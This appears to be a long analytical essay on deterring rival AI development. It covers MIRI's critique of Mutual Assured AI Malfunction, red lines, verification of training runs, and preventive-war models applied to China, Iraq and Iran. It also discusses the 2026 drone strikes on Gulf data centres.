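The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, considers the lack of a good line the main flaw in MAIM. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets three conditions for a red line. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, the state making the threat must be able to monitor it, and it must be possible to communicate the line clearly.

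A line at fully automated AI research might fail the first two conditions. MIRI argues that this is the latest point at which a rival could respond, because systems that write software one month could be designing a decisive cyberweapon soon afterwards. It also expects salami slicing, in which each new model speeds up AI research a little more and no single release justifies an attack.

Drawing the line earlier creates other problems. A line early enough to prevent recursive self-improvement would cover much of the industry's ordinary work, because training a model to be better at programming also makes it better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and a foreign government has to make the same prediction from whatever its spies can gather.

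MIRI also found a circular argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which suggested that states could demand inspections by threatening sabotage. But a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To avoid this problem, it would have to threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, and the threat would begin to look like blackmail.

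Hendrycks and Khoja disagree about the time available. They say most projections put the period between the start of a recursion and superintelligence at months to years, long enough for a rival to notice and respond. If the period turned out to be shorter, the inspections MAIM calls for would help states enforce earlier lines. This reply answers the objection about lateness better than the one about circularity, because states would still have to get the inspections first.

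They also defend vague limits by pointing out that the law relies on deliberately vague words such as "reasonable", and that tax law, which mostly avoids such words, is particularly fragile. The analogy leaves out the courts. A driver who disagrees with the police about what was reasonable can ask a judge to decide, and both sides have to accept the ruling. No judge can settle a disagreement between two governments over a training run, so whichever acts first imposes its own interpretation.

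The early, limited sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja would use as a warning may not settle such disagreements either. MIRI's essay describes how such a warning could fail, based on tabletop exercises about AI races. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept developing AI, though more slowly. Sabotage became routine, and nobody treated it as a signal to stop. These exercises are a small sample, as the essay acknowledges, but they suggest that saboteurs can use salami tactics too. A saboteur who moves in small steps may never do anything dramatic enough to mark a line.

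MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power in data centres. Factories and data centres are easier to find and count than capabilities inside a model. But everyone would have to give up, or at least postpone, many of the benefits of advanced AI. Both countries already have large data centres, so a threat to enforce such a line would also be compellence.

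### Vague or arbitrary?

If AI has no natural line, a government can choose an arbitrary one, such as a compute threshold, or keep its limit vague. A vague limit would keep a rival from stopping just short of it, as Iran did with Israel's line in 2013, or from complying with its exact wording while making progress in some other way. It also doesn't go out of date when developers find a more efficient method.

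People can obey a precise limit even if it is arbitrary. A company can check whether it has used 10²⁶ operations, but not whether it has alarmed officials in Beijing. If it crosses the line anyway, both governments know that it did so deliberately. The number can also acquire meaning over time if everyone keeps to it.

The choice between announcing a line and staying vague depends partly on how much the rival fears war. Suppose each of the ten steps is worth 10 to the rival, and the defender will go to war over one of them. If the defender announces that it will fight over the seventh step, a rival that would lose on balance from war takes six and stops. If the defender stays vague, the rival may think the trigger is equally likely to be the fifth, sixth, seventh or eighth step, and so see a 25 per cent chance of war in taking the fifth.

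If the rival would lose 100 in a war, the fifth step is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 100, or −17.5, so it stops after four steps, two fewer than under the precise line. If the rival would lose only 20, the fifth step is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20, or 2.5, so it takes the step and runs a 25 per cent risk of a war that the precise line would have prevented.

Vagueness works best against a cautious rival with a lot to lose, but a state that fears permanent domination by another state's AI may not be cautious.

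The answer also depends on how a government intends to respond when someone crosses the line. An arbitrary threshold is good enough to trigger a report or an inspection, since a mistake means some paperwork for a company and governments can revise the threshold the following year. But it is a poor reason to attack a data centre, because a model just above the line may be harmless and one just below it may be dangerous. Governments could set precise lines for mild responses and less specific conditions for violent ones. Using the mild responses would give them some practice at agreeing on what they had seen before anyone had to decide whether to use force.

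## Can a rival tell what a dual-use capability is for?

A government can enforce a line only if it can see what its rival is doing and work out the purpose. In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis explained why purpose matters even between states that have no wish to attack each other. A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, a problem known as the security dilemma. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. A peaceful state can reassure its neighbours by building fortifications if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, but otherwise it will buy the same things as an aggressive state.

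His examples included railways as well as weapons. Railways carried goods in peacetime and armies in wartime. When Britain and Russia divided Persia into spheres of influence, the Russians wanted assurances that Britain would not build threatening railways in the British sphere.

### Distinguishability and integration

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe adapted Jervis's question to dual-use technology. They use the term "distinguishability" for how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Warships are easier to distinguish than drones because they have guns and armour that cargo ships lack, and shipyards build them differently. Many military drones look like civilian drones and come from similar factories. Distinguishability also depends on whether armed forces keep a technology in different places from civilians, and how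 quickly they could convert the civilian version.

Their other variable is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector will see beyond what the inspection is meant to check. An inspector in a uranium enrichment plant learns mainly about enrichment, but one who visits a drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones also learns about the motors, power systems and production capacity behind the country's other drones. An enemy could use this information to choose bombing targets, and a competitor could use it to copy products.

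The table shows what Vaynman and Volpe expect from each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to an agreement. Example: long-range missiles since about 1970 | States can agree but will restrict inspections. Example: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Example: nuclear material | A "dead zone" in which agreements fail. Examples: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970 |

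One study examined 24 technologies and counted 29 cases, because some technologies changed category over time. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing inspection system.

Missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and wanted to inspect both missile and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for both. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites, while missiles had moved into underground silos. Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

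Early satellites did so little that American intelligence could usually tell what each was for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, which Washington considered civilian. The Americans could not prove that the Shuttle was harmless, and they did not want Soviet inspectors near their satellites. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

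The first of those rounds is probably the best evidence for the theory. In June 1979 the same two governments signed a treaty on missiles while making almost no progress on anti-satellite weapons, so bad relations alone cannot explain the failure.

Nuclear energy shows how states can accept inspections of a technology whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear know-how. But they did not expect the inspectors to learn much about their armed forces, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb, because Moscow would then have less reason to attack.

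The evidence for the theory is uneven. Only two cases fall in the most favourable category, and both concern space or rockets. Motor vehicles count as a dead-zone case, but it is hard to know how much governments ever wanted to limit them.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applied their framework to the inputs to a general-purpose model, its capabilities, the products built on it and how people deploy them. He found ambiguity at every stage. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help battlefield medics decide whom to treat first, and a customer service model could analyse intelligence. He thought computing power offered the best chance of distinguishing military from civilian uses, though the computers that model the climate can also simulate a war.

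### When inspection helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often fail to limit arms because the inspection access that would reassure a rival would also help that rival attack.

Their model can be simplified as follows. A state has promised not to arm. Cheating costs it k and produces a weapon with probability s before its rival can react. The weapon would improve its position by G. Keeping the deal is worth R, which it loses if the rival catches it or the finished weapon comes to light. Let d be the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Ignoring the delay before gains and losses arrive, the state keeps its promise if:

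[s + (1 − s)d] × R ≥ s × G − k

If s = 0.2, G = 100, k = 2 and R = 30, monitoring has to catch at least half of these attempts. If the state could arm faster, so that s = 0.3, monitoring would have to catch just over 90 per cent.

Inspection also has an upper limit. Suppose that inspections good enough to catch more than 60 per cent of cheating would reveal so many weaknesses that the rival would do better to attack than to keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires catching at least 50 per cent of it, the two sides can settle on anything between 50 and 60 per cent. If it requires catching more than 60 per cent, they have no deal, although both would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman find that without this upper limit, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

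Fear for Saddam Hussein's safety appears to have limited how much inspection Iraq would accept in the 1990s. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed his weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites tied to his security, and continued to do so after suspending the programmes. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman think fear for his safety explains Saddam's behaviour better than a wish to keep Iran uncertain about his weapons, though he could have had both motives.

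In the early 1930s, Britain's military stocks had run so low that a minister referred to the "bareness of the cupboard". The government opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed to France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth. The great powers did limit battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide from ordinary spies.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce what an inspection reveals. In the early 1980s the United States demanded access to Soviet missile sites at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave inspectors less access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Inspectors could also measure neutrons from the warheads, which let them tell the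 banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

Vaynman's two studies give different reasons why missile talks succeeded after failing in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe say that the rockets themselves had changed, and cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that described the growing differences between Soviet missiles and space launchers. The disagreement matters for AI because engineers can work on better monitoring, but no one can count on military and civilian models becoming more different.

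Better instruments may not settle how much inspection is enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspectors might spy. Each government chose its number by a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not by a scientific calculation. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

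American opponents of a complete test ban could always point to one more way to cheat. For instance, a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it would be, so both sides in the debate could choose the assumptions that suited them.

### How much does an alarm prove?

A seismic instrument can also give a false alarm when an earthquake resembles a bomb blast. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitoring may miss cheating but never produces a false alarm, so any alarm proves that a state cheated. Real intelligence about a rival's AI projects would produce false alarms as well.

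Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has a secret AI project. An intelligence test catches 80 per cent of such projects, but also raises an alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is no project. In 1,000 situations like this, 50 would involve a project and the test would catch 40 of them. It would also raise 95 false alarms in the other 950. The chance that an alarm is correct is therefore:

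40/(40 + 95) ≈ 30 per cent

An official who hears only that the test catches 80 per cent of projects could easily think an alarm means there is an 80 per cent chance that a project exists.

Attacking on such an alarm makes sense only if leaving a real project alone would do at least 2.4 times as much harm as attacking a rival that has none. A government that expects a real project to lead to permanent domination might judge the first mistake ten times as harmful as the second. It would then attack whenever the chance of a project was above one in eleven, so it would act on this alarm even knowing that the alarm was probably false.

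False alarms also weaken the threat, which works only if complying makes a rival safer. If every alarm leads to an attack, a single test gives a rival with a project an 80 per cent chance of being attacked and a rival without one a 10 per cent chance. But if the test is repeated every month and its errors are independent, a rival without a project has a 72 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm within a year, and a rival with one is almost certain to. Holding back then reduces the risk by only 28 percentage points, instead of 70.

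Successful deterrence makes this worse. If the threat persuades most rivals not to start a project, and the chance that a rival has one falls from 5 to 1 per cent, then the chance of a project after an alarm from the same test is only about 7 per cent. A government that still trusted alarms enough to attack would mostly attack rivals that had complied with its threat.

A rival could wait for a second alarm from a different test. If the second test is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, two alarms mean about a 77 per cent chance that a project exists. But only 64 per cent of real projects would set off both alarms, and waiting takes time. The errors may also be related, since chip purchases and electricity use would both jump if a company built a large commercial data centre. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips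 and prepare to sabotage a suspected secret project, when China is only getting ready to offer a nationwide cloud computing service. Software that sorts the intelligence could add more errors.

A 30 per cent chance is still a good reason to ask a question through a private channel or request an inspection.

### Shared sensors and secret capabilities

A state under attack also has to work out what the attack is for. *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), by James Acton, a physicist who studies nuclear policy, examines this problem. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles, but they also help missile defences detect conventional ones. In a conventional war, China might attack the satellites to help its conventional missiles get through, and Washington could conclude that China was blinding it before a nuclear strike. Some American communications satellites also serve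 both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack on them could cause the same confusion.

Acton calls this mixing of nuclear and conventional systems entanglement. Posen had worried about conventional operations that wear down a country's nuclear forces, but Acton showed that even an attack that damages no nuclear weapons can look like the start of a nuclear war. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Acton and two co-authors add that one country's remedy can create another danger. For example, China is developing a warning system that could let it launch its nuclear missiles before an incoming attack destroys them, but the system might misidentify an American missile test as an attack.

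There is little direct evidence about how governments would react to an attack on their sensors. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. But Russia had no reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow, and the same was true when its bombers were attacked a year later. An American or Chinese attack on the other's sensors would be a much harder test of restraint.

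A state could remove some of this doubt by showing its rival what it has, but the rival could then look for a countermeasure, which may make the capability less useful. Keeping it secret also has a drawback, because a secret capability cannot deter anyone in peacetime. Brendan Green and Austin Long examine this trade-off in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). They expect a state to be more willing to reveal a capability if it has other ways to do the same job and the rival would struggle to respond.

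In the 1980s, the United States revealed some of its military plans and concealed others. Its navy said publicly that it would hunt Soviet missile submarines in a war. The US government kept secret a programme called Canopy Wing, which was meant to disrupt the Soviet high command's communications and depended on weaknesses that Moscow could fix. East German intelligence found out about it anyway.

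By this reasoning, a government should hide an AI system that can break into networks, because a rival that learned of it could repair the flaws it exploits. The government has less reason to hide the size of its data centres, which the rival can see from space. States may therefore choose to show little of what their rivals most need to know about AI.

### What monitors could learn about AI

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on each side seeing what the other is doing, and AI Frontiers doubts that they could see enough. Chips, computing power and data centres are easier to watch than better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient ways of learning from data, which may matter just as much. Progress could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it, and the work is spread over many companies and sites. A spy with enough access to judge a laboratory's progress can usually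 steal its methods too, so the laboratory cannot tell whether a rival is monitoring its work or trying to catch up.

The United States and China differ in how well they can observe each other's AI development. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which lets Americans study them. But American laboratories have had weak security, and China's government faces fewer restrictions when it watches for foreign spies. Either country could also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

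An agreement could provide some of the information that spying cannot. Daley considers one in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop its training runs, but each would be less likely to be surprised by the other's.

Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might check compliance with such a rule in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the developer would keep enough information about each run to explain these records. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and governments would track chip sales so that none went missing. If a secret run used 1 per cent of the declared chips and left a record on each, checking 300 chips at random would give a 95 per cent chance of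 finding at least one of the chips used. Inspecting declared chips would not detect a run on undeclared ones.

| Method | What could it show? | What would it miss? | How far along is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power supplies | That a large data centre exists, and roughly how big it is | What the chips are doing | Works now |
| Chip counts and usage records | How much computing the declared chips have done | Undeclared chips, and runs split between companies or countries | A design: no US–China agreement requires it |
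| Cryptographic reports from the chips | That a run stayed below a limit, without revealing the training method | What the model is for, and runs on other chips | Researchers have tested ways to limit leaks in six narrow tasks, but not against a hostile state |
| Examining a model's inner workings | In principle, how the model would behave | Much of it, with present methods | Early research that experts do not accept as proof |

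None of these methods is comparable to the neutron measurements of the 1987 treaty, which inspectors could check against an agreed physical standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for recognising a dangerous AI system before it does harm.

Even a perfect check on training would leave gaps. Efficiency gains make any computing limit outdated, and developers can make a finished model more capable without a new training run by letting it do more computing each time someone uses it. Monitoring would also have to work during training, because discovering a forbidden run after the developer has copied the model would be too late to serve as a warning.

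Monitoring would also reveal more than the size of a run. Daley points out that a series of innocent-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computers are and how quickly it could mobilise them. Better AI tools might later extract still more from the same stored reports. He wants "filterability", meaning that the system separates the answer about compliance from all other information and lets the inspected country check what information was sent out. He considers it unproven that this could work against a determined state.

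The difficulties can worsen each other. A country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about what a capability is for. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. A better sensor does not necessarily help, because it may also collect more of the secrets the country wants to protect.

Joint experiments might slow this cycle. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests adopted many of their ideas. Daley recommends something similar for AI, with much shorter rounds of work. Both governments would have to want an agreement. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

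Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate how states use AI rather than what they build. Other states can often observe an attack without inspecting the laboratory behind it, but they can respond only after the damage is done. A government might accept that for cyberattacks or armed drones, but not for a system it expects would leave it unable to respond.

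## Would a state attack rather than be overtaken?

A government that expects a rival to leave it unable to respond later has a reason to attack now. Strategists call this a preventive attack. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so a deal could leave both better off. But nobody could hold the rising state to a promise to treat its rival well once it is stronger. Advocates of American restraint over AI face the same difficulty.

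### How large and how fast

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how far power has to shift before this difficulty causes a war. In his model, two states divide a prize worth 1 each year. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize for good, but the war destroys a fraction d of its value. The rising state would win with probability p this year and p + Δ next year. Each state values a gain next year at δ times the same gain now. The declining state attacks if:

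(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ)

The left side is what it expects from fighting now. The right side is the most it could get by waiting, which is the whole prize this year and, from then on, whatever remains after the stronger rival takes as much as it could win by fighting. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition becomes much simpler:

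Δ(1 − d) > d

The declining state then attacks if it gains more by fighting now instead of later than the war destroys.

Suppose war destroys a fifth of the disputed benefits (d = 0.2), each state values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's (δ = 0.9), and the rising state currently has a 30% chance of winning (p = 0.3). Fighting now is then worth 0.7 × 0.8/0.1 = 5.6 to the declining state. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps to 0.7 next year, it could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of each year's benefits from fighting, which leaves at most 0.44 for the declining state. Even if the declining state receives all of this year's benefits, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.44/0.1 = 4.96, so it attacks.

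Now suppose the same rise comes in four equal yearly steps. The rising state could leave its rival the entire prize for four years and still do better than by fighting today. The declining state could get up to 6.33 by waiting, so both prefer a deal to a war. A slow shift gives the rising state time to compensate its rival for not attacking. An AI lead that took decades to build would allow such concessions, but the fully automated research that Hendrycks and colleagues fear might not.

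### Attacking on suspicion

In Powell's model, both states know how power will shift. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines a rival that chooses whether to start a weapons programme, which takes time to produce a weapon. If the other state can see that choice perfectly, peace prevails, because the rival knows that starting a programme would bring an attack. If the rival can hide the programme, it may try to reveal the weapon only once it is built, so the other state may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

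A simplified version has three quantities. Let r be the chance that the rival is secretly arming, L the loss from letting a real programme finish and C the cost of a war that would stop it. Attacking makes sense if:

r × L > C

If L is 100 and C is 20, the state attacks when it thinks the chance of a programme is above 20 per cent. If its generals promise a quick war that lowers C to 5, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. A rival that understood this would arm only about one time in 20, and 19 of every 20 attacks would then hit a state with no programme. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that are not arming.

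AI combines the difficulties of both models. Much of its growth is commercial, so there may be no single decision for a threat to deter, and companies can hide a good deal of their work.

### China, Osirak and Iraq

In July 1963 President Kennedy, who feared that a Chinese nuclear bomb would be intolerable, had Averell Harriman sound out Khrushchev on whether the Soviet Union would act against China's programme or accept American action. Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban. Khrushchev showed no interest. American military planners studied air strikes and sabotage, but Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that a few Chinese bombs would hardly change the balance of power, since the United States could still destroy China. An attack might also miss part of the programme. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked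 strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

In Powell's terms, the Americans expected a small Δ and a large d. Their analysts also wrongly expected China's first bomb to use plutonium. It used enriched uranium, so an attack on plutonium production would have missed the source of its material. In 1969 a Soviet official asked an American how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. China had a few weapons by then, and Moscow did not attack. President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after China's first test.

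Israel expected to suffer much less for attacking Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because Iraq was already fighting Iran. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses Iraqi sources, concludes that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without an organised effort, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret programme to build one. The programme had made substantial progress by 1991, when Iraq's defeat in the war over Kuwait brought in inspectors who dismantled it. The raid on Osirak left Saddam in power with a stronger reason to want a bomb, whereas Powell's model assumes that a war settles the contest permanently.

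The United States removed Saddam Hussein in 2003 and then found that he had no active nuclear programme. Debs and Monteiro think American leaders acted rationally on evidence that turned out to be misleading, because they could not rule out that Saddam was arming and expected to defeat him at an acceptable cost. They reject the common view that misperception and irrational behaviour caused the war. The political scientist David Lake replied that the Americans had badly misjudged both Iraq and what the occupation would cost.

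North Korea was much closer to a bomb than Iraq was, but the United States did not invade it. In *Debs Monteiro v Lake debate on Iraq War* (Debs, Monteiro and Lake 2013), Debs and Monteiro explain that a North Korean bomb would change relatively little, because Washington had few good military options against North Korea even without a bomb there. Their explanation is plausible, but analysts can usually find costs and benefits to fit a war after it has happened. A better test would be whether officials at the time compared the two countries in this way.

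### Iran since June 2025

Iran denied wanting a nuclear weapon while enriching uranium far beyond what its power reactor needed. The enrichment gave Iran something to bargain with, and its leaders may have hoped that rivals would hesitate to provoke a country so close to a bomb. But uncertainty about whether Iran would build one also gave its enemies a reason to attack before it could retaliate with a nuclear weapon. In March 2025 American intelligence officials told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, while Israel's government argued that it could build one soon.

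Trump's threat to bomb Iran was fairly clear at first. In March he wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, reportedly giving him two months to reach a deal, and said publicly that there would be bombing without one. Talks began in April. Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before the next round was due. Asked on 18 June whether the United States would join the attack, Trump said, "I may do it. I may not do it." The next day the White House said he would decide within two weeks, but American forces struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan a few days later. The vague timetable probably did more to preserve surprise than to persuade Iran to give way.

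The attack also interrupted the inspections that had kept track of the programme. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, were due to visit it the next day. The inspectors still don't know exactly where the plant is. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that they have since visited the Bushehr power station but none of the bombed sites. The agency's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent dates from the day Israel first attacked.

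On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the first strikes killed Khamenei. Trump still defends the war as necessary to prevent an Iranian bomb, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump Awaits Steps from Iran to End the War*, while Tehran denies that it is building one. Killing a country's leader goes well beyond destroying its centrifuges, so prevention was probably only one of the aims.

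The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June, which soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). The United States resumed large-scale strikes on 8 July, according to the Russian state agency TASS (*US waiting for Iran’s next move on ending war*). Two days later, Trump said the ceasefire was over but the talks would continue (Abdalla, *Trump says US will keep talking to Iran but ceasefire is over*, 2026). Washington has since relied mainly on sanctions and a naval blockade.

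The attacks have had mixed results as prevention. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites since June 2025, which is a real delay. But inspectors no longer know how much highly enriched uranium Iran has or where it is, as they did before the attacks. Libnanews points out that a failure to verify the uranium is not evidence that Iran has diverted it to a weapon. In Debs and Monteiro's model, however, this kind of doubt leads states to attack on suspicion.

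Iran has reasons to maintain the doubt. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that the request for inspections was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Coe and Vaynman described this problem, in which inspection helps an attacker. Iran also told the IAEA that it would not discuss inspections while Trump was openly threatening new strikes, according to The Insider's *AP*, a Russian-language summary of Associated Press reporting. American threats therefore help prolong the uncertainty that Washington cites to justify them. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026). A week earlier, The Insider reports, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, had urged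 the government to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The attacks may yet affect Iran as the Osirak raid affected Saddam.

Trump's threats have become vaguer since the summer. In early November he called new attacks "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress in negotiations (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). On 4 December he said the United States could "finish them off whenever we want" but was waiting for Iran to act. Schelling thought a compellent threat needed a deadline and a specific demand, but Trump set no deadline and did not say exactly what Iran had to do.

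Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said the same day that his country was open to talks, although it had been attacked three times during earlier negotiations. Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới* adds that Iran wants compensation and a guarantee against further attacks. Iran's security chief insists that the enriched uranium will stay in the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). If Iran gave up the uranium, it would have less to bargain with, so it would have to trust an American guarantee more than its recent experience justifies.

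### Drones against data centres

Early on 1 March 2026, the day after the Iran war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and knocked out banking apps across the region, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* (2026) says a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also targeted that day, and describes the strikes as the first wartime attempt to destroy a cloud computing centre. But CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) dates the first attack in Bahrain to 30 April.

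Iran then threatened many more attacks than it carried out. On 11 March its Revolutionary Guards listed 29 offices and data centres across the Middle East as targets, including sites belonging to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and Amazon. On 31 March they threatened to attack 18 mostly American technology firms the next day. Those attacks had not happened when Truthdig wrote about the threat in April. On 21 July Iran struck the Bahrain site again, this time with missiles. According to CNN, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres between them by August, including one in Iran that the Americans hit in response. CNN names only Amazon as a victim.

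Iran carried out its threat against one company, but the others also faced costs. Insurers raised their prices for data centres or refused to cover them, and some investors reconsidered their plans. Amazon's sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

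These strikes seem to strengthen Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are vulnerable. Cheap drones were enough to damage them, and an insurer told CNN that owners can do little to protect such buildings from bombs. But some of a data centre's work can continue elsewhere after the building is lost. Amazon urged its customers to move their work to other regions, and cloud companies keep spare capacity for such emergencies. Repairs are also slower in a war zone, especially when the enemy strikes the same site twice, so an American company whose data centre burned down in peacetime might recover much sooner.

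The strikes also show that a country at war may attack computers that have both civilian and military uses. Iran said it had hit the Bahrain site again because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon has large military contracts, and Responsible Statecraft cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude model, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to help identify targets in Iran. Truthdig doubts that the Gulf sites did much of this work, because the armed forces could use data centres outside the region and Amazon keeps its top-secret service apart from its commercial one. Iran may have cared more about the economic damage, since it was also attacking its neighbours' refineries and tourist attractions.

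Iran was already at war when it made these attacks, and it was trying to punish the United States and the Gulf states that host American forces, so these were not preventive attacks on AI development. Iran was not competing for the lead in AI, and there is no sign that it expected to slow the training of American models, or that the sites it hit were training any of the most advanced ones. Iran widened an existing war, whereas a state that bombed a laboratory in peacetime to stop a model from being finished would be starting one.

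### Would a nuclear power attack over AI?

Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when its enemies attacked, but the United States and China, the countries with the most advanced AI, both have them. If a war between them would destroy half the prize, d is 0.5 and Powell's simpler condition requires Δ to be greater than 1. Δ is a change in a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and no shift in power would be large enough to justify attacking.

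Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, doubted that AI would let a country escape nuclear retaliation. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of its rival's submarines and mobile missiles at once, and the rival could keep improving its ways of hiding them. As long as the rival could strike back, even a large lead in AI would not let another country dictate to it.

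*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on how much protection nuclear weapons give. James Fearon argues in his chapter that even AGI could not make a disarming first strike reliable. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its computers off networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. Karl Mueller thinks a government might still attack if it wrongly expected its rival to gain a perfect first strike, because leaders act on what they believe. Miles Brundage worries that such a government would feel it had no choice.

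The reassuring result from Powell's model also fails if a state holds this kind of belief, because the model assumes that a war next year would be as destructive as a war today. If AI let one state disarm all the others, that state could win a later war with little damage to itself, and its rival would have much more to lose by waiting.

Suppose a country values its present position at 50, nuclear war at 5 and domination by a rival at 0. Let q be the chance that the rival will dominate it if left alone. If attacking meant certain nuclear war, the country would attack only if 50(1 − q) were less than 5, so q would have to be above 90 per cent. But if a raid on data centres carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war and otherwise ended the danger, it would be worth 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 5 = 45.5, and q would only have to be above 9 per cent. If the raid carried the same risk but worked only half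 the time, q would have to be above about 16 per cent.

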